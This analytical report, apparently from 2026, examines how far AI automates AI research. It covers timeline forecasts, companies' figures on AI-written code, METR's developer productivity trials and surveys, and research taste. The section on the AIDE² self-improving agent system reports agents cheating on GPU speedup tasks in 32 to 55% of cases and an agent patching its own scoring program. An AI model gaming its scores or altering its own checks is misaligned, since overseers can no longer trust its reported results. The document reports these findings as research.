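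Their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed little. It put actual progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland thought his original median of 2030 for superhuman coding now looked more accurate than the model's December 2028. Three months later, he expected a more demanding milestone, AI that could replace a company's entire research staff, to arrive in 2027.

METR's report was the largest reason for that change. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues now estimated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though in August it had been well behind. Research may have sped up in between, but such a large shift in the estimates also shows how little outsiders had known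 about AI's contribution.

The group used the new evidence to estimate, in several ways, when an AI could replace the research staff. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of which tasks AI performs gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of labour uplift gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to cases in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times, gave a median of February 2027. These methods rely on much of the same information about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

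They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts cover what is technically feasible if nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would make them impossible to score.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He still believes this, and in his reply to critics he rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But in autumn 2026 he changed his view of how much AI research depends on the missing abilities.

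Patel was persuaded by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics answer that AI proves theorems but has shown little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory. A system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could therefore achieve a lot.

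Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks the transformer could have been invented two years earlier than it was, because researchers had already identified attention as a useful method. Patel now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

His earlier forecast that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away hasn't failed, since that time has not passed. The argument from mathematics persuaded him, a well-informed sceptic, but that doesn't show it is correct. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was still 2040 in the discussion that Patel hosted two weeks later.

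### Bias or noise?

If forecasters consistently underestimate AI, most of their wrong forecasts should be too low, including on questions chosen before the results were known. In the AI Digest survey, two of the seven numerical forecasts in the table were about right, three were too low and two were too high. Steinhardt's exercise gives stronger evidence of underestimation, since three of the four benchmarks ended above the forecast, but it covered only one year.

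The respondents to the AI Digest survey, recruited mainly through X and the website's own newsletter, were far from typical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad results. Those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the following year about as well as those who expected them later. Expecting superintelligence early could lead to forecasts that were too high, such as the 8-hour time horizon that Greenblatt had thought plausible for August 2025.

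The errors in the low forecasts for 2026 look more one-sided, but they are not independent. Those attributed to Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both depend on METR's assessment of one company, Anthropic, and Patel cites the same assessment. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, several of the forecast errors will be smaller than they now appear.

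The history of revisions is better evidence of a bias. Someone who weighs evidence well shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was reacting too little each time. He then broke the pattern by moving it later, and he may have done so just before the evidence changed direction.

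*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that many people also reacted too slowly in 2026, and that the November revisions mostly make up for earlier failures to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. But Amodei's forecast about code had given outsiders some reason for doubt. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

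Forecasters have generally done better when they had a series of past results to extend. In 2025 they had such data for benchmarks but much less for real-world effects, which Epoch AI suggests is one reason the two kinds of forecast differed in accuracy. There was almost no public data on the speedup in AI progress before November 2026, so forecasts of it, including new ones that extend a single year of acceleration into 2027, should have wide error margins in both directions.

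Most of what Owen's interviewees predicted in 2024 can't be scored until 2029. Six expected AI to take over no significant part of their work. That already looks likely to be wrong at Anthropic, which reported that Claude was "leading" more than 26% of its AI research work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The two who expected agents to write code and run experiments from a plain description seem closer to being right. The forecast that productivity would rise by 20 to 50% at most is harder to judge, because it applied only to AI that assists a researcher.

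## Which parts of AI research AI does now, and whether it can choose what to try

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and helping to run their experiments, while people still chose most of the research questions. The companies have published several figures on the extent of this automation, which measure different things. None measures how good AI is at choosing what to try.

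### Writing code

According to The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google's New Code Now AI-Generated*, Google announced at a 2026 conference that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers then approve it. The share was 50% the previous autumn and just over a quarter in October 2024. The 75% figure covers the whole company, including code unrelated to AI research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts only code merged into production, so it leaves out much of the throwaway code that researchers write to test ideas. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic thinks the 80% figure is an underestimate even for production code, because the company can't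 trace every line Claude wrote and because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining code.

Neither company's share of AI-written code measures how useful that code is. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. Some of the extra work is valuable, though. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody would have done it.

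Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The company has Claude review every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's public website. People still have to look for the others, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that the company's developers have to check AI-written code line by line because too often it doesn't work.

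### Running experiments and reading the results

Anthropic gives each new model the same small research problem. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these results don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

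Owen's interviewees in 2024 thought AI would struggle with faults in large training runs, among other things. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

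OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar change. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of tasks to sort the text its coding agents produced by stage of research. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of every kind of work, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for help with broken experiments, and one team had stopped holding regular help sessions. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

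OpenAI also reports that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Ten hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as ten hours it spends solving a problem.

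The companies have published less about how AI interprets results. Scientists in general already use AI heavily for this. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 34% of ordinary sessions and 48% of those with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. But the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than analysing it.

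### How much of the research AI leads

The share of code leaves out everything researchers do besides coding. In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the share of all AI research work that AI performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. 吕's *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the results for August:

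| Level | What it means | Share of Anthropic's AI research work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | AI at least collaborates | Over 90% |
| 4 | AI leads: it does most of the work from start to finish | 26% |
| 5 | AI works fully autonomously | None |

At level 4, a person sets a broad goal, supervises, checks the result and makes the final decisions. For example, when a data-processing system fails overnight, an engineer gives Claude the error report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the system and writes an explanation.

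The rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August is steep, but Anthropic admits that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective. Many tasks may have been just below that line in February, and a modest improvement could then have moved them across it together. The figures also don't measure research taste. A person sets the goal at level 4, so AI could lead all of Anthropic's research without deciding what to investigate.

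OpenAI has named its targets for automating research after human jobs. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

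This definition doesn't specify how often the intern has to succeed or how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those tasks involved older models, so the current rate of intervention may be lower. OpenAI's 2028 target is also less than full automation as Cotra defines it, because the researcher would work under human supervision.

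### An agent that rewrote another agent

A company could remove people from one part of the cycle by having an AI agent improve the agents that do research. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that Weco AI, which develops such agents, announced a system of this kind on 14 July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works.

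AIDE² could change only the agent's harness, the code around a language model that determines what the model sees, what it tries next and how it checks its work. The language models themselves stayed the same. The system repeated four steps:

1. An outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, read the research agent's code and past results and proposed a rewrite.
2. The rewritten agent, running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, attempted a set of tasks, such as training a small model or improving another agent's prompts. It had a fixed budget and could see its scores on public data.
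3. The agent submitted one solution to each task, and the system scored the solutions on hidden data.
4. If the average hidden score was the best so far, the rewritten agent replaced the old one.

The fixed budget prevented an agent from winning by spending more. The hidden data made it harder to win by tailoring solutions to the public scores.

The system ran for eight days without human help. It tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The first two rewrites the system kept were among its first six proposals, but the other five took 79 more proposals. In two further runs, it kept only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

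Most of the changes would be familiar to an engineer who builds agents:

| Problem | Original agent | Agent after seven rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Which solution to work on next | Always the one with the highest score | Divides its attempts among five strategies, and regularly tries a new strategy on the best solution |
| Growing record of past attempts | Sends the model the whole record each time | Sends a short summary, so prompts are 7 to 50 times shorter |
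| Repeated errors | Leaves the model to find them in the record | Lists up to three common errors once at least 15% of attempts fail |
| Solutions that fit only the public data | No safeguard | Reminds the model that hidden data will determine the score |

The improvements carried over to new problems. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any task used to select the agent.

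Srikanth and colleagues also tested how often the agents cheated. They asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then inserted the programs into real training code to see whether the gains survived. The original agent's gains counted as cheating in 21 of 38 cases (55%), and the final agent's in 12 of 38 (32%). With so few cases, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, and Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused it.

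The agent had some influence over how the hidden tests were scored. In one task, a single failed test crashed the scoring program and ruined the whole result, until one of the rewrites added a patch that prevented this. The patch repaired a real fault, but an agent that can alter its own scoring could also make the test easier. Some of the rise in the hidden score may come from the patch rather than better research, although that wouldn't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

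### Why the loop may not feed itself

The same outer agent, designed by Weco's engineers, proposed all 99 rewrites. Each rewrite built on the last, but the improved agent never proposed any itself. For progress to accelerate as in Forethought's model, the improved agent would have to be better than its predecessor at finding the next improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this by giving the improved agent the outer role. They had the version from halfway through the run propose rewrites in three runs of 50 steps each, and compared it with three runs of the engineers' agent from the same starting point. The final scores were almost equal, 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. More runs would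 have been too expensive.

An agent can become better at research tasks without becoming better at designing agents, because the two jobs require different skills. AIDE² selected agents that found good solutions within a small budget. The outer agent, which designs the other agents, has to work out from many long and noisy records why an agent fails and judge which change would help in general. Improving other agents was one of the three kinds of task used for selection, so the two jobs overlapped somewhat, but AIDE² did not select directly for skill in the outer role.

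A fixed test also limits how far an agent can improve. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. Researchers at Cambridge and their collaborators have proposed a way around this limit. AIDE² was still finding improvements at step 85, so it may not have reached such a limit within eight days.

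### Work with a checkable answer

AIDE² could judge every rewrite by a numerical score. In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents a similar advantage in studying how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, a problem closer to real research. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings with each other.

Anthropic scored them by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, for instance, a method that reached 70% would have closed half of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. As in Weco's experiment, Anthropic reported results on data the agents had not trained on, and it removed patterns from the data that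 would have let them guess the answers.

The agents did far better than the people, but they worked about ten times as many hours. The agents' methods didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and defined the score, which is much of what Cindy Wu called the hard part of research in her exchange with Patel.

AI does less well on tasks when nobody can define in advance how to score them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported testing six models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest models on its general index of ability. Kapoor and his colleagues' system also received low marks for its two research projects.

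The gap is closing in at least one kind of open-ended work. Anthropic sorts its staff's coding sessions by difficulty, and the hardest group contains problems where the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like. Claude's success rate on these rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The exact numbers are unreliable because another copy of Claude judged success and the mix of tasks changes over time, but a 50-point rise is hard to attribute to those two factors alone. These sessions are also easier to judge than most research, because an engineer can usually see whether a program has stopped crashing.

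### Tests of research taste

Research taste is the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. AI seems to do little of this at the companies so far. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produced between January and August. That measure probably understates AI's influence, because a decision to drop a project takes a few words while the code for it takes thousands. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

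A few experiments have tested whether AI could do more. In one from 2025, cited by Chan and colleagues, Jiaxin Wen and others had an AI system read two ideas from published papers and predict which had scored higher on benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64% of the time and human experts 49%. The system had been trained on thousands of similar pairs, and ordinary models did no better than chance. The test also didn't cover deciding which ideas are worth trying, because the researchers who published them had already done that.

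AI can also produce ideas that look better than they are. Srikanth and colleagues cite two studies led by Chenglei Si. In the first, reviewers found a language model's ideas more novel than those of human experts. In the second, researchers carried out both kinds of ideas, and the model's advantage shrank. So a company that judged AI's taste by its written proposals would overestimate that taste.

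The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers took a wrong turn on an open-ended problem. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

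This comparison is unfair to the researchers because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had made mistakes. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the model's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. If the two sets were representative of weak and strong choices, at least two-thirds of the researchers' choices would have to be weak for the model to beat them more than half the time overall. The researchers probably still had better judgement. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because both models were tested on the same moments.

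### Two readings of what people still do

Anthropic interprets this evidence in two ways. On the cautious interpretation, Claude never develops good research taste, so people still choose the directions, but this is only a single-digit percentage of the work, and each researcher can direct far more work than before. If the share were 5%, Amdahl's law would allow the research staff to work up to 20 times faster. On the bolder interpretation, taste is another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as it did with explaining jokes, so even that small share will shrink.

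Clark co-wrote Anthropic's article, and both interpretations rest on his argument that AI research is mostly engineering. Anthropic concludes that the acceleration would compound even if AI lacks taste. That doesn't follow from the 5% figure alone, because a fixed human share of the work limits how much AI can speed up research. The gains would keep growing only if people could keep directing more work, or if AI took over some of the choices about what to try.

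The opposite reading is that choosing experiments determines how fast research goes, even if it takes few hours. Suppose AI can prepare 100 experiments a week, but a company has enough chips to run only 10, and one idea in ten is good. If the company picks at random, it will find one good idea a week on average. If a researcher's picks succeed three times in ten, it will find three. Faster coding that let AI prepare 1,000 experiments wouldn't change either result, because the company could still run only 10.

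Both companies show signs of this. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. The 5% in the cautious interpretation could therefore grow as the rest of the work takes less effort, even if AI's judgement doesn't get worse.

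The evidence up to late 2026 supports the first reading for everyday decisions within a project. Investigations consist largely of small choices about what to check next, and AI is quickly getting better at these. There is much less evidence for larger choices, such as what a team should work on for the next few months. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, and Anthropic's tests cover single steps in problems that a person had already selected. Larger choices are also slow to test, because a company may have to let AI direct a project for months before it can tell whether the project was worth doing.

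## What AI tools do to the speed of individual engineers and researchers

A randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 found that AI made experienced developers slower. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, but the trial still matters because it also measured how well people judge AI's effect on their own speed, and most of the later evidence depends on such judgements.

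### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The projects were ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks averaged about two hours, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Many earlier studies had counted lines of code or changes submitted, which AI can increase without adding anything useful. Defining the tasks before the coin toss avoided this problem.

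When AI was available, developers could choose whether to use it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The table converts the results into minutes for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time when developers could use AI | Minutes for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 37 |
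| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 37 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less | 46 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 |

The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the trial is better evidence that AI slowed these developers down than it is of the size of the slowdown. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. They misjudged only how AI would affect their speed, and their estimates of that effect barely changed after they finished the tasks.

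### Why the developers took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them:

- The developers expected AI to help, so they kept using it when it didn't.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in such code.
- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.
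- AI didn't know the unwritten rules and history of the project.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They were also idle slightly more often. Checking and cleaning up AI's work took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial, so a common objection is that they were inexperienced with the tools. But those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours. With only 16 developers, comparisons between small groups are unreliable, and Becker and colleagues couldn't rule out that better use of the tools would have helped.

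The slowdown probably depended on the kind of work. *Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) contrasts the trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Participants in the earlier trial all wrote the same simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but guessed that it had made them only about 35% more productive. So people don't always overestimate AI's help, and subtracting a fixed amount from their estimates would not correct them.

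AI research includes both kinds of work. Writing a short script to test an idea is closer to the task in the Copilot trial, while maintaining the code for large training runs is closer to what the developers in METR's study did.

### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

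| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| The ten who returned | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| The 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but neither rules out that AI had no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

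An experiment can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. If the developer has to do all nine either way, AI reduces the total from 36 hours to about 17. But if the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to turn the work down. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

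The data are not enough to correct these faults. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes them and finds a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time, and 25% for the developer with the largest estimated gain. These modest figures suggest that developers were still too optimistic about the tasks they submitted, but they provide no evidence about the tasks developers held back.

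METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, though it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the acceleration from recent models as material, a slightly more confident assessment. The developers were also turning down paid work to keep using AI. This is further evidence of a speedup, but they may have valued the tools partly because using them takes less effort. Developers in the first trial had also liked working with AI, even though it slowed them down.

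METR has considered other designs. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, as in the Copilot trial, but these would be less like real work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the tools, but even fewer of them might agree to take part.

### What staff report

As trials became harder to run, companies and researchers relied more on surveys. Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes a survey from August 2025. Anthropic published another in February 2026 in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and risks. The Decoder reports the result of a third, on Claude Mythos Preview. For comparison, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders,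 most of whom don't work at a leading AI company.

| Date | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic technical staff | Median 2 times, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff | Median 4 times |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers in METR's survey | Median 3 times for speed, 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work |
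| By November 2026 | Anthropic staff, informally, according to Cotra | About 12 times |

The apparent eightfold rise at Anthropic in little more than a year comes from surveys of different groups of people. Earlier surveys for system cards concentrated on heavy users of Claude. The one in February deliberately included people who maintain the company's infrastructure, and Anthropic describes its results as more modest. The median was twice as high a month later, when Anthropic asked different people about a stronger model. The figure of 12 covers internal models that outsiders can't test.

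METR's respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. This rise is much slower than Anthropic's, although respondents gave the first number from memory and the last is a guess.

### Problems with the surveys

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, criticises the survey of 16 staff in detail. Anthropic had used the survey mainly to decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around the model. Anthropic initially reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

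METR objected to the small sample and the answer options. The lowest probability staff could select was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who saw a 1% chance gave the same answer as someone who saw a 45% chance. According to the survey's introduction, Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of ability, and one heading was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Such wording could encourage people to play down what the model can do.

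Five of the 16 had first answered that replacement was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted only these five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. METR found that one of them never directly answered the question again. It saw no sign that Anthropic had pressured anyone, but noted that people may feel less free to answer candidly in a conversation than in a survey.

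These faults would mostly make the model look weaker. METR's remaining objection is that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, since participants in its 2025 trial overestimated how useful AI was. The survey could therefore be wrong in either direction, and only the objections about sample size and poor judgement clearly apply to the reported productivity gains. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, because other evidence supported that conclusion.

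METR's own survey has weaknesses too. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

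METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be more objective than the person doing the work. It also recommends asking about value instead of speed, because the two can differ greatly even when everyone answers accurately.

### When saved time overstates the gain

Consider a researcher who spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work and 4 hours having AI build a website for a project. METR uses a similar example. The gain depends on how one counts it:

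1. Building the website by hand would take 30 times as long, or 120 hours.
2. The whole week's work would therefore take 156 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to be 3.9 times as fast.
3. Without AI, however, the researcher would never have built the website and would have spent the 4 hours on ordinary work.
4. Suppose the website is as useful as 8 hours of ordinary work. The week then produced as much value as 44 ordinary hours, a gain of only 1.1 times.

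When a survey asks people how long their current work would take without AI, they give the first answer, 3.9. The second answer, 1.1, is closer to labour uplift, because the value of the work is what matters for research. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have been answering the question about time. In the company's 2025 survey, staff reported that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude.

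Such work still has some value. Kwa gives the example of a colleague redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. If AI cuts a 25-hour job to one hour and a sensible researcher chooses to do it, the result should be worth at least one hour of ordinary work, though not necessarily 25. Even one hour may be too high an estimate, because people sometimes write code with AI for fun.

People can also overstate savings by forgetting the time they and their colleagues spend checking the work. Suppose an agent saves an engineer three hours of coding, but the engineer spends an hour checking the code and a colleague needs an extra hour to review it. The team saves one hour, though the engineer may remember saving three. Fixing bugs that appear months later can take up the remaining hour.

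*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers who kept their individual gains from AI tools, but whose review time, bugs per developer and failures per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. In a separate test listed in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. Measuring time only until the tests pass therefore overestimates the time saved.

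Checking is also becoming a larger part of the job at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. Employees now build tools to monitor the agents instead, which saves reading time but means they see less of the work.

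Some measurements also cover only the work where AI helps. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of seven staff members using Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. METR treats these estimates as upper limits. The method leaves out everything the staff did without Claude Code, so by Amdahl's law the gain across their whole job would be smaller.

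### When saved time understates the gain

Measuring only the tasks people did before AI leads to the opposite error, understating the gain. Nobody would run an experiment that takes six weeks to program by hand if its result is worth only three weeks of a researcher's time. If AI cuts the programming to two days, the researcher gets that result for two days of work. A study of the researcher's old tasks would miss this gain, while a survey about current tasks would count it as six weeks.

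The true gain therefore usually lies between the two measures, if people choose their work sensibly. METR's trials used tasks that developers had chosen before they knew whether they could use AI, so the trials left out some of the work that only AI makes worthwhile. The 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic in April are an extreme case of such work. The gap between the two measures should grow as agents improve.

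AI can also change the quality of work without changing its speed. Some developers in METR's second experiment said the quality of their finished work, such as how much testing or documentation they added, depended on whether they could use AI. If a task takes two hours either way but the AI version is better tested, the measured speedup is zero, even though the next person to change the code may save a day.

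An agent can also save an engineer time even when it works more slowly than the engineer would. It might take three hours on a task that the engineer could do in two. But if the engineer spends only 20 minutes instructing it and checking its work, that leaves 100 minutes for other tasks.

METR tried to avoid both errors in its survey by asking how long it would take, without AI, to produce equally valuable work. The median answers to its three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2, compared with 3 for speed. METR had expected a bigger difference. The gap may be small because people think about speed even when asked about value.

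### Outside estimates for Anthropic

Greenblatt responded to the fourfold figure from March in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He complained that Anthropic hadn't explained what staff were estimating. If staff meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, the labour uplift could be far lower. He guessed about 1.55, and thought well-informed employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic also believed that the true figure was somewhat below 4.

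Kwa's estimate, based on how much code staff produced, is higher. He assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and estimated a labour uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. This figure depends on how verbose AI's code is. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. With a factor of 1.8, near the middle of that range, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2.

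Wilmers and colleagues add evidence that doesn't rely on self-reported speed. They followed the same employees over time and found that these employees produced more code as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase didn't come merely from hiring more productive people. However, an increase in code doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in research.

For spring 2026, an uplift of between 1.5 and 3 fits this evidence better than the fourfold gain that staff reported. The later figure of 12 is harder to assess because it comes from informal remarks. Greenblatt thought staff had exaggerated by a factor of about 2.6 in March. If they were still exaggerating that much, the true uplift would be between 4 and 5. Greenblatt had written that an uplift of 4 would roughly halve his estimate of the time until AI contributes more to AI research than people do, from five years to two and a half. But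 he calculated that this uplift would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

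## Whether harder problems and limited computing power cancel the gain

Greenblatt's figure for the speedup in AI progress is much smaller than the one for the labour uplift behind it, partly because research needs computing power as well as labour. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a similar gap, with AI making engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

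Even this smaller gain could fade over time, because each improvement tends to need more research than the last. A shortage of chips for experiments also limits how large the speedup can be. Either constraint could stop progress from accelerating further, though a company would keep the progress it had already made.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

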